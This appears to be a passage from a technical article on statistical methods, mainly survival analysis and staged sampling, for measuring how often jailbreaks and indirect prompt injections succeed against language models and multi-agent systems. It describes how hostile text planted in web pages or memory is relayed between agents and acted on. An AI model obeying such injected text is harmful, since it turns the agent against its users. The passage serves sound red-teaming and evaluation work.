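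The agent obeys in 50 of the 200 runs at the first step. Only 90 runs, all with short documents, reach the second step, and the agent obeys in nine of them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the two-step risk is 1 − (0.75 × 0.90), or 32.5%. With a larger context window, the risk would have been 41.5%. The estimate is lower because it assumes that the 60 runs lost before the second step would have behaved like the 90 that remained. Separate curves for the two kinds of document would not help, since no long-document run reached the second step.

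The tester can calculate limits on the risk. If none of the 60 lost runs would have ended in an attack, the risk is 59 in 200, or 29.5%. If all of them would have, it is 119 in 200, or 59.5%. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about how the lost runs would have ended.

Crashes and budgets can cause the same problem. Crashes do so if, for instance, hostile text tends to break the tool that reads it. If a red team abandons goals that look hopeless, the easier ones remain in the risk set, and the team's curve overstates how soon attacks succeed. A spending cap may have a different effect, because it ends the longest conversations first.

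When a full context window or a crash stops a run, the run is censored if the stop would happen only in the test and the tester wants to know what would have happened without it. If the product would also stop at that point, the run has really ended, and the stop is a competing event.

Runs that never encountered the hostile text were never in the risk set for obeying it. If the tester includes them, survival software will treat them as runs that lasted 20 steps without obeying it, which makes the estimated hazard too low. A run that first encounters the text at step six should join the risk set at step six, or the tester can measure time from exposure instead.

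### Ten tries with the same prompt

The simplest repeated attack is to send the same request again. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small models this way, using 60 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. Topol sent each request to each model word for word until the model complied, up to a limit of ten tries.

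| Model | Jailbroken within 5 tries | Jailbroken within 10 tries | Survival at 10 tries | Reported median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.93 | 6 |

Every prompt had the same ten-try limit, so survival at the limit is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR). Survival at earlier tries adds information about when attacks succeeded. Phi-3 Mini, for example, complied with 26 prompts in the first five tries and only five more in the next five.

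The reported medians appear to cover only the successful prompts. In one category, for example, a single prompt out of 20 worked on Llama, and the median is 7, presumably the try on which it worked. The reported figures can't be survival medians. A median survival time is the first try by which at least half of the prompts have succeeded, and Llama and Qwen never reached that point. For Phi-3 Mini, it must lie between the sixth and tenth tries, because 57% of prompts had still failed after five tries and 48% after ten.

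A median of this kind can mislead someone choosing a model. Llama and Phi-3 Mini both have a median of 2, although Phi-3 Mini complied with five times as many prompts. In a log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, Phi-3 Mini was weaker than the other two models (*p* < 0.0001), and Llama and Qwen did not clearly differ (*p* = 0.48).

The limit of ten tries was the same for every prompt, so the censoring is non-informative in the statistical sense, as Topol's list of limitations assumes. Topol also calls the censoring "informative", but in the sense that a model that resists every try has shown some robustness.

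Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, since testing stops at the first response it flags. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag a response within ten tries for 9.6% of prompts, even if the model never complies. That is close to Llama's measured rate and above Qwen's. Topol's judge, a larger Llama model, disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 cases, but this figure combines false alarms with missed jailbreaks. Someone would need to read the ten flagged responses from Llama and Qwen to know whether the low rates are real.

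### Time to first jailbreak

*Helpful to a Fault* measures time in a larger unit, the strategy, which is a plan with several phases for pursuing a harmful goal. Judge models check whether the target agent has completed each phase, and a jailbreak requires all of them. The automated attacker, STING, tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts (four versions of each of 44 goals) and stopped at the first success. A strategy can last anywhere from a few turns to the limit of ten, so the unit varies in length.

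The paper plots the discovery function, *D*(*s*) = 1 − *S*(*s*), which is the share of prompts jailbroken by strategy *s*. It summarises the curve by adding up its heights:

restricted mean jailbreak discovery = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(10).

A prompt that succeeds on the first strategy adds to all ten terms, and one that succeeds on the tenth adds to only one. If half of the prompts succeed on the first strategy and the rest never do, the total is 5. If half succeed on the tenth instead, the total is 0.5, although the ASR is 50% in both cases. The total is also 5 if every prompt succeeds on the sixth strategy, with an ASR of 100%, so the measure is useful alongside the ASR but can't replace it.

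Among five models tested in English, Qwen3-Next had the highest restricted mean and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Their ASRs on prompts that did not name the tools to use were 82.9% and 25.9%, respectively. The confidence bands around the curves are probably too narrow, because they treat the 176 prompts as independent even though each goal has four prompts.

To compare languages, the paper fits a Cox proportional hazards model, stratified by goal:

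*h*ᵢ(*s* | *x*) = *h*ᵢ⁰(*s*) × exp(*β* · *x*).

Each goal *i* has its own baseline hazard, *h*ᵢ⁰(*s*), which can vary freely from one strategy to the next. The characteristics *x*, here the language, multiply that baseline by a constant called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 for French would raise the hazard from 2% to 3% for a hard goal and from 20% to 30% for an easy one. Because the model is stratified by goal, it compares French with English only within the same goal, so a difference in difficulty between goals isn't mistaken for a difference between languages.

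These are the 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios relative to English:

| Language of the attack | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
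| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Jailbreaks came more slowly in Hindi and Telugu for Qwen3-Next, but faster in French, Ukrainian and Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash. This is decent evidence against the idea, common in chatbot research, that less widely used languages are reliably easier to exploit.

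Based on the conversations, the paper attributes the low ratios for Qwen3-Next mainly to imperfect use of tools, so they may not reflect caution. The agent made many of the expected calls, but the results did not achieve the purpose of the phase. The hazard of a complete jailbreak combines the effects of caution and incompetence. Recording the phase at which each strategy stopped, and whether the agent had refused, would show how much of the difference comes from incompetence.

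### Two studies outside security

The same methods work for any event that happens at most once. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, asked nine models 700 exam-style questions, then used up to eight follow-up messages to press them to change their answers. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one were censored at turn eight. The data covered 36,951 turns.

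Only conversations with a correct first answer entered the risk set, which is the right rule for studying whether pressure makes a model abandon a correct answer. But for a model with weaker knowledge, the conversations that qualify are mostly about its easier questions, so its curve isn't directly comparable with a stronger model's. Li and colleagues partly adjust for this by including each question's subject and difficulty in their statistical models.

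A sudden change of content between consecutive messages was associated with a much higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But the data failed a check of the proportional hazards assumption for this variable, so its effect differed from turn to turn. The 4.7 is therefore a kind of average and could be too high for some turns and too low for others. An accelerated failure time model, which assumes that each characteristic stretches or shrinks the time to failure, predicted survival much better, with an average squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox model.

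Li and colleagues also turned the curve into a warning system. The chance that a conversation still consistent at turn *t* will fail within two more turns is

1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*).

If survival is 60% at turn four and 45% at turn six, a conversation that survives turn four has a 25% chance of failing by turn six. The system gave an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 failing conversations. It also gave an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that reached turn eight without an error. Some of these alerts may not have been false alarms, because a conversation censored at turn eight might have failed at turn nine.

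In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents could claim a small reward or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, agents claimed early in 14,025 (16.6%). The paper reports 17.6%, which appears to be an average over experimental conditions. About 6.2% claimed at the first step.

The paper also reports a median time to claim of 17 steps out of 20, which is probably an average of medians from separate conditions, some of which had no true median. As with Topol's medians, it can't be a survival median, because more than 80% of agents never claimed. It also doesn't fit as a median among the agents that did claim, because they took fewer than five steps on average. This follows from the paper's restricted mean (the average number of steps before a claim or the end of the game), which is 16.47. Agents that never claimed account for at least 15.7 of that (0.824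 × 19).

After the first step, the hazard averaged only about 0.7% per step. The pooled curve falls partly because agents with higher hazards leave first, so the fall alone doesn't show that agents become more patient once they have resisted the first temptation. The models had very different hazards. GPT-4o-mini's was nearly flat, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was highest at the start. The paper analyses only 15 claims from GPT-4o-mini, against 4,545 from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

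### Why a falling hazard need not mean a hardening model

Suppose a tester has 1,600 prompts. Half of them have a 50% chance of success on every try, and the other half never succeed.

| Try | Prompts at risk | Of these, able to succeed | First successes | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 50 | 6% |

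The hazard falls by more than three-quarters in four tries, although neither the model nor any prompt has changed. It falls because prompts leave the risk set once they succeed, so prompts that can't succeed make up a growing share of those that remain.

In general, if each prompt has a fixed chance *p* of success per try, the hazard at try *t* is

*h*(*t*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ⁻¹] / E[(1 − *p*)ᵗ⁻¹],

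where E is the average over prompts. This is the average of *p* among prompts that have failed so far. It falls whenever *p* varies between prompts that can still fail, and it can never rise. A rising hazard is therefore much more informative than a falling one. Apart from chance, it means that something changed between tries, such as an attacker learning from earlier failures or a long conversation wearing down the model.

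To check whether a falling hazard reflects a real change, the tester can keep trying each prompt after it first succeeds, starting every try in a new conversation. The share of all 1,600 prompts that succeed will then be about 25% on the first try, the fourth and the hundredth, unless the model or the attack has changed.

Topol found a falling hazard for Phi-3 Mini and describes the first six tries as a "vulnerability window" in which the model's safeguards weaken and resetting the context might help. The attacks were single-turn, and the description suggests that each try started afresh. If so, the model had no memory of earlier tries and a reset would do nothing. Differences between prompts can explain the whole pattern. Phi-3 Mini complied with 80% of the misinformation prompts but only 25% of those about illegal activities.

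Topol also suggests that a model with a high ASR and a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. This seems backwards, because a falling hazard means the risk is greatest at the start. Phi-3 Mini complied with 43% of the prompts within five tries.

The same selection may explain a surprising result in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. Conversations with more cumulative change in content had a lower hazard, and Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual change. But a conversation has to last to accumulate much change, and those that last may have involved questions the model knew well. The paper argues that the effect is genuine because the accelerated failure time model also shows it. However, that model appears to summarise change over each whole conversation, in which case long survival would itself produce high totals. The paper also describes the conversations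 with the most cumulative change as its high-risk group. They failed after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

Research on repeated sampling has reached a similar view of the hazard from another direction. If a prompt has a chance *p* of success per attempt, the expected ASR within *N* attempts is

ASR(*N*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᴺ].

The shape of this curve depends entirely on how *p* varies across prompts, especially on how many prompts have a very small *p*. Earlier studies fitted a power law, in which every doubling of the number of attempts cuts the share of unbroken prompts by the same proportion. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested this on open models with up to 400 harmful prompts and as many as 10,000 random variations of each, and found that the proportion grew with the number of attempts. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts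 to above 2 after several hundred, so a doubling cut the share of unbroken prompts by about 7% at first and by at least 75% later.

Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of *p* is roughly normally distributed across prompts. For two Qwen models, this method used the first 100 variations to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A method that assumes a fixed power law was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

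Censoring matters here because some prompts never succeed. Biroli keeps them in the fit with a small but unknown *p*. Fitting each prompt separately and dropping those with fewer than three successes would have raised the estimated typical chance of success per attempt for Llama-3.1-8B from about 6% to 13%. The size of the dataset also limits what the end of a curve can show, because after enough attempts only the hardest prompt is left and the curve describes that prompt rather than the model.

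These percentages are not rates of real harm. Human auditors found that only 14% of the responses the main judge had flagged from one Qwen model were harmful. The predictions remained accurate with a stricter judge, so the evidence is stronger for the shape of the curve than for its height.

### System cards as curves

Some developers publish the share of test scenarios in which an attack has worked by a given number of attempts. Each figure is a point on a cumulative incidence curve, with attempts in place of time. For Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, the curve rises from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat.

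If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of succeeding in every scenario, the curve would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come close to 100% by the 20th. Instead, more than a fifth of scenarios withstood 200 attempts, so most of the risk must have been concentrated in some of the scenarios. An operator would want to know what the other scenarios had in common.

With safeguards, the figure for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts was 57.1%. A safeguard can lower the curve by stopping attacks in some scenarios, which lowers the level at which the curve flattens out, or by making every attempt less likely to work, which mainly delays success. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 2% would greatly reduce successes after one attempt, but attacks would still succeed in 98% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Telling these cases apart requires earlier points on the curve as well as the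 figure at 200 attempts.

A curve that stays at zero, like the one for Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, is evidence only about the attacks tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Many published figures are rates per attempt, with no curve. VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.8 system card reported that, without safeguards, attacks on browser agents succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is 1 minus the attack success rate, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

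OpenAI's August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 gives average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for three versions of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The same average per attempt can lead to very different results over repeated attempts. An attacker with 200 attempts on each scenario would succeed in 3.77% of scenarios if attacks always work on those and never on the rest, but in 99.95% if every scenario has a 3.77% chance of success on each attempt. Developers could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the attempt on which each scenario's first success occurred and the number of attempts made on scenarios with no success.

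## How many runs a stage-level estimate needs

Fewer runs reach each later stage of an attack, so a test yields the least evidence about the last transitions. Suppose 30% of runs reach the second stage and 20% of those reach the third. Then only 6% of all runs reach the third stage, and getting 50 observations there takes about 833 runs (50/0.06). By chance, a test of that size will yield fewer than 50 nearly half the time. Raising the chance of getting at least 50 to 92% takes about 1,000 runs. Even 50 observations give an imprecise estimate. If the attack continues in 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 37% to 63%.

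In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi found that GPT-4o-mini encountered the hostile text less often when it was in the fifth tool result than when it was in the second. At the measured rates, 50 encounters would take about 143 runs with the text in the second result and 1,000 with it in the fifth. Rashidi could have afforded more runs, since all 460 in the study cost less than 36 cents in total. But the study had only 20 scenarios, so 1,000 runs would have meant repeating each one 50 times, and repeats add much less information than new scenarios.

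### Intervals for small counts and zeros

The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. For *s* successes in *n* runs, with *p̂* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When *s* is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

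The rule of three is a quicker way to bound the success rate when no runs succeed. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for small *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*.

| Result | Wilson upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 56% | 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 16% | 15% |
| 0 of 164 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

All three results come from Wang's study. The 0 of 164 result combines every undefended text attack on the two Claude models. For large samples, the rule of three gives a slightly smaller upper limit than the Wilson interval because it leaves a 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval leaves 2.5% on each side. The rule of three doesn't work for three runs because its assumption that *p* is small fails.

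The choice of interval method matters most when there is least data. Wang describes all the intervals as Wilson intervals, but the reported upper limit of 46% for 0 of 6 matches the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. The Wilson limit is 39%. For 0 of 164, the two methods differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

A tester can also work backwards from a given rate to the number of clean runs needed to rule it out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that, at a 5% risk of error, 299 clean runs are enough for a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur also calculates how well a clean result on 520 prompts distinguishes a model from one with half its harm rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is nearly 14 times as likely from the safer model. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very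 weak evidence. These figures assume that the trials are roughly independent.

### Why recording stages does not sharpen the success rate

It is easy to assume that a tester who records four stages instead of one outcome will get a more precise ASR. This isn't so when every run is followed from the start. Let *n*₀ runs begin, and let *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ reach the later stages. The product of the stage fractions is

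(*n*₁/*n*₀) × (*n*₂/*n*₁) × (*n*₃/*n*₂) = *n*₃/*n*₀.

The middle counts cancel, leaving the ordinary ASR. In the earlier example of 200 runs, the product is 45/200, and the 95% interval is 17% to 29% whether or not anyone recorded the stages.

The uncertainty cancels in the same way. For a fraction *p̂* estimated from *n* runs, the variance of its logarithm is approximately

Var(ln *p̂*) ≈ (1 − *p*)/(*np*),

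because a small error in *p̂* changes ln *p̂* by that error divided by *p*, and the variance of *p̂* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With the observed counts, this comes to 1/*n*₁ − 1/*n*₀ for the first transition, 1/*n*₂ − 1/*n*₁ for the second and 1/*n*₃ − 1/*n*₂ for the third. They add up to 1/*n*₃ − 1/*n*₀, which is exactly the figure for the ASR on its own. In the example it is 1/45 − 1/200, or 0.017.

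Modeling stages makes the ASR estimate more precise only if different transitions are estimated from different runs. Censored runs are one way to get this. Suppose the tester adds 200 short runs to the 200 full ones and stops each short run just after the first agent writes to memory. The first transition is then estimated from 400 runs, and the variance falls from 0.0172 to 0.0156. The reduction is only about 10% because the short runs add no information about the later transitions, where most of the uncertainty lies. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves a stricter limit for tests that score only the final result. If the decisive event always comes at the end, unfinished runs reveal no outcomes, no matter how the evaluator chooses which runs to continue.

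Pooling runs across surfaces also adds data, if the second agent treats stored text the same way whether it came from a web page or a PDF. Starting runs midway through the attack helps most.

### Starting runs midway

A tester can place the system in a state where hostile text has already reached memory and test only what happens next. When separate sets of runs supply each transition, the errors are independent and the variances add:

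Var(ln *P̂*) ≈ Σ (1 − *p*ⱼ)/(*n*ⱼ*p*ⱼ).

Here *P̂* is the estimated ASR, *p*ⱼ is the success rate at stage *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the number of runs at that stage. The table below compares 100 runs at each of three stages with 300 runs from the start.

| Stage rates | ASR | Variance, 100 runs per stage | Variance, 300 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.75, 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0125% | 0.57 | about 27 |

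In the first row, midway starts widen the 95% interval from a factor of 1.23 either side of the estimate to a factor of 1.32. In the second row, they make an estimate possible where full runs usually would not. The staged interval is still wide, at a factor of 4.4 in each direction, but about 96% of tests with 300 full runs would produce no successes, so the variance of 27 for full runs is only nominal.

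For three stages with equal rates, the staged design has the lower variance when each rate is below about 42%, which corresponds to an ASR of about 7.5%. With unequal rates, the variance also depends on how the runs are divided among the stages. If the rates are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.01, splitting 300 runs equally gives a variance of 1.0, compared with 0.74 for 300 full runs. The best split makes *n*ⱼ proportional to √((1 − *p*ⱼ)/*p*ⱼ), which puts about 263 of the 300 runs at the last stage and cuts the variance to 0.43. To choose this split, the tester needs a pilot to estimate the rates roughly.

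The comparisons above are by number of runs, but a run that covers one stage usually takes fewer resources than a full one. In the first row of the table, an attack goes through an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 2.05 stages before it stops. If every stage takes the same resources and the tester ends a run when the attack stops, 300 single-stage runs take as much as 146 full runs. The estimate from those full runs would have a variance of 0.024, so the staged design is slightly more precise when the two are compared by resources instead of runs.

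This works only if the midway states resemble those that real attacks produce. When Wang planted hostile text directly in memory, DeepSeek carried out the attack in none of 24 runs. When a first agent, also DeepSeek, had copied the text into memory from a poisoned web page, the second agent carried out the attack in all eight runs. A tester who used the planted memory to estimate the last transition would have predicted an ASR of zero for a chain in which every attack succeeded. The two scenarios also differed in other ways, including the number of agents, but a tester who builds states by hand will often introduce such differences.

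It is safer to save states from real runs and restart from them. Each saved state has to include files and databases as well as the conversation. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, saves the file system and the matching conversation after every tool call, because restoring only the conversation would leave the agent mistaken about its surroundings. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) restarted conversations from saved midpoints and found more failures per token than full reruns did in all three domains it tested. It chose its restart points selectively, which is a good way to find failures but means that the share of restarts that fail is not an estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

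### Milestones in tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have started agents partway through tasks since at least 2024. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues estimated how likely an agent was to complete long tasks that it almost never finished. They divided each task into ordered milestones, used a human-written solution to start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and combined the success rates.

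Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method for bias on ten tasks that agents could sometimes finish. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone, starting the later milestones from saved runs that had passed the earlier ones. When they counted a full run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimate was consistent with the full runs on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the estimate was too low on every task, and its interval missed the measured rate on seven. On a task about quantities of freon, the milestone estimate was 56%, but 91% of full runs got the right answer.

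The missing successes came from runs that reached the answer by another route. Attacks can also skip stages, and a chain that doesn't allow for this will underestimate the attack success rate no matter how many runs the tester makes.

Højmark and colleagues also prove that milestones never increase the variance, but they assume that each milestone gets as many runs as the whole end-to-end test. A task with three milestones therefore gets three times as many runs, though shorter ones, which explains the apparent conflict with the first row of the table above.

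The one miss under strict grading was on the hardest task. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, while 1 of the 100 full runs succeeded. One success is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the miss is weak evidence against the method.

In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues worked out, in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, what a tester can conclude when an agent fails at every milestone. They reanalysed a task from Phuong and colleagues in which the agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty full runs without a success would put the upper limit on the success rate at 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. The same number of failures spread over four milestones gives a limit of 0.088⁴ for one complete run, or about 1 in 16,600, but the improvement comes entirely from the model's assumptions.

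The conclusion also depends on how far a failure sets the agent back. Suppose the chance of ever completing the task must stay below 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that limit for up to 185 tries, counting each try at a single milestone. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports it for only 10. Attackers often keep their progress. Hostile text that has entered an agent's memory may still be there after the agent has ignored it once, so the attacker doesn't have to get it in again.

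Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, whatever happened earlier in the run. Their test can't check this assumption, which can fail when the same cause affects success at several stages. Suppose 10% of injections are worded so that every agent in a chain obeys them, and the rest never work. A tester who uses a fresh injection at each of two stages will measure 10% at each and predict an ASR of 1%. The true ASR is 10%, because an injection that passes the first stage always passes the second. Restarting from saved states avoids this error because each state contains the injection that led to it.

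### Splitting for very rare events

Physicists and engineers have long used a related method, called splitting or subset simulation, for events too rare to observe directly. The method ranks a sample by how close each case came to the event, discards all but the closest, generates new cases from those, and repeats. The product of the fractions kept at each level estimates the probability of the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that sets the levels from the data during the run.

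Subset simulation can need far fewer runs than direct sampling. To measure a probability *P* to within about 10%, direct sampling needs roughly 100/*P* runs, which follows from setting (1 − *P*)/(*nP*) equal to 0.1², with *n* as the number of runs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is ten million runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that subset simulation needs about 100,000. They estimated how often jailbreaks would occur in a population of mostly harmless users, and scored closeness to a jailbreak from the internal activity of a safety classifier. When at least one user in 1,000 was hostile, their estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6%. However, the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, so this doesn't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

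The levels in these studies are thresholds on a score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for instance, samples prompts that produce increasingly severe responses. With a score, the tester can conveniently place the levels so that a fixed share of cases, often 10%, passes each one. The system's design fixes the attack stages, so one stage may let through 90% of attacks and the next 0.1%. With stages, though, an engineer knows which component to repair.

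### Repeated runs of the same attack

The formulas so far treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of one attack tend to have the same result. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this tendency. It is zero if repeats are no more alike than runs of different attacks, and one if they always agree. With *m* runs of each attack, the true variance is larger than the simple formula gives by the design effect,

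1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model. Treating all 495 of a model's runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on those 99 problems alone. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering research questions.

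Repeated runs at a temperature of zero are almost copies of each other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 test cases and 6,750 runs, calculates that treating the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Wang's runs also used a temperature of zero. The 164 Claude runs without a successful attack cover two models in four scenarios, with about 20 runs per combination. If *ρ* were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 24 independent runs, and the upper limit would be 14% instead of 2.3%. If *ρ* were 0.7, they would be equivalent to about 11, with a limit of 26%. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from these runs, because they all had the same result.

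Repeats show whether a result is reproducible. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attack cases three times, and 25, 25 and 29 attacks succeeded. The small spread means rerunning those cases is unlikely to change the ASR much. But for new cases of the same kind, the interval for the ASR from one set of 60 is still 30% to 54%.

With a fixed number of runs, more scenarios are therefore better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeats of the same task. With 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

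### Coefficients, pooling and smoothing

Regression needs even more data, because every transition has its own coefficients. A rough rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. In the 200-run example, the second agent read the stored text in 90 runs and the attack stopped before that in 30, so the data would support about three coefficients for that transition. Comparing five models on six surfaces requires nine coefficients (four for the models and five for the surfaces), so it needs 90 cases of the rarer outcome. If 6% of runs reach the transition and half of those continue to the next stage, that means 3,000 runs.

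Hierarchical models make better use of sparse data by letting each surface borrow from the others. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a framework of this kind, HiBayES, for evaluation data with repeats inside tasks and tasks inside domains. In a simple version, the estimate for a surface with *s* successes in *n* runs is

(*s* + *κμ*)/(*n* + *κ*),

where *μ* is the average rate across surfaces and *κ* is the number of runs that the average is worth. Suppose *μ* is 40% and *κ* is 10. A surface with 45 successes in 90 runs gets an estimate of 49%, almost the same as its own 50%. A surface with 0 of 3 gets 31%, which comes mostly from the other surfaces. The model learns *κ* from how much the surfaces differ, and a handful of surfaces can't establish that well. If one surface really is much safer or more dangerous than the others, the model will hide this until that surface has enough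 runs of its own.

Smoothing can do more damage because it is often a default setting. TraceToChain, for example, avoids zero probabilities by adding one to every count. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the formula

(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1)/(*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2),

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *c*ᵢ is the number of moves out of *i*, and *m* is the number of transient states. Adding one does little harm when moves are common. For a move that really happens once in 1,000 times, though, a state with 50 recorded exits and *m* = 5 gives an estimate of at least 1/57, or 1.8%.

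The errors compound along a chain. Claude Haiku's 20 two-agent runs all stopped at "exposed", the first stage. With three transient states and two absorbing ones, smoothing gives a 4% probability to each of the four moves that never happened. The next two states have no data, so each of their moves gets 20%. The fitted chain then predicts an ASR of 7.1%. If the analyst allows only moves to the next stage or to "stopped", the prediction falls to 1.1%. Both predictions are products of the modeling assumptions, so the Wilson interval of 0% to 16% is a better summary of Haiku's results.

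### A plan for 600 runs

Suppose a tester can run a two-agent system 600 times and has written 100 attack scenarios, each with its own task and injection. The tester does not know the true rates. Hostile text persists in 30% of runs, the second agent reads the text in 20% of those, and the agent carries out the attack in 25% of the runs where it reads the text, so the ASR is 1.5%.

| Part of the test | Runs | Expected result |
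|---|---|---|
| Each scenario twice, from the start | 200 | 60 persisted, 12 relayed, 3 executed |
| Three restarts from each of the 60 persisted states, stopped if the text is relayed | 180 | 36 more relayed |
| Restarts from the 48 relayed states, to give each one four continuations | 180 | 45 more executed |
| Clean runs without an attack | 40 | A check for false alarms |

Two runs per scenario is a reasonable number. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the best number of runs from the cost of a new problem relative to a run. With the correlations it measured, two or three runs are justified when a scenario costs as much to write as 20 runs. A single run per scenario would also make it impossible to estimate *ρ*.

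The tester should look at the first 200 runs before doing the rest. If the ASR is 20%, starting runs midway helps little, and doing more full runs is simpler. If no hostile text persists, there are no states to restart from. The tester could then write more scenarios to tighten the limit on the first transition, or borrow states from runs in which another model wrote to memory. The tester could use the borrowed states to measure how the second agent handles such text, but shouldn't multiply that rate into an ASR for the original system.

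If the results are as expected, the estimated ASR is (60/200) × (48/240) × (48/192), or 1.5%. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 2.3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs that share a scenario or a starting state, the interval widens to about 0.8% to 2.8%. This is close to the interval from 560 full runs that each use a different scenario, but this plan needs only 100 scenarios. It also provides 192 observations of the last transition, compared with about 34 from the full runs.

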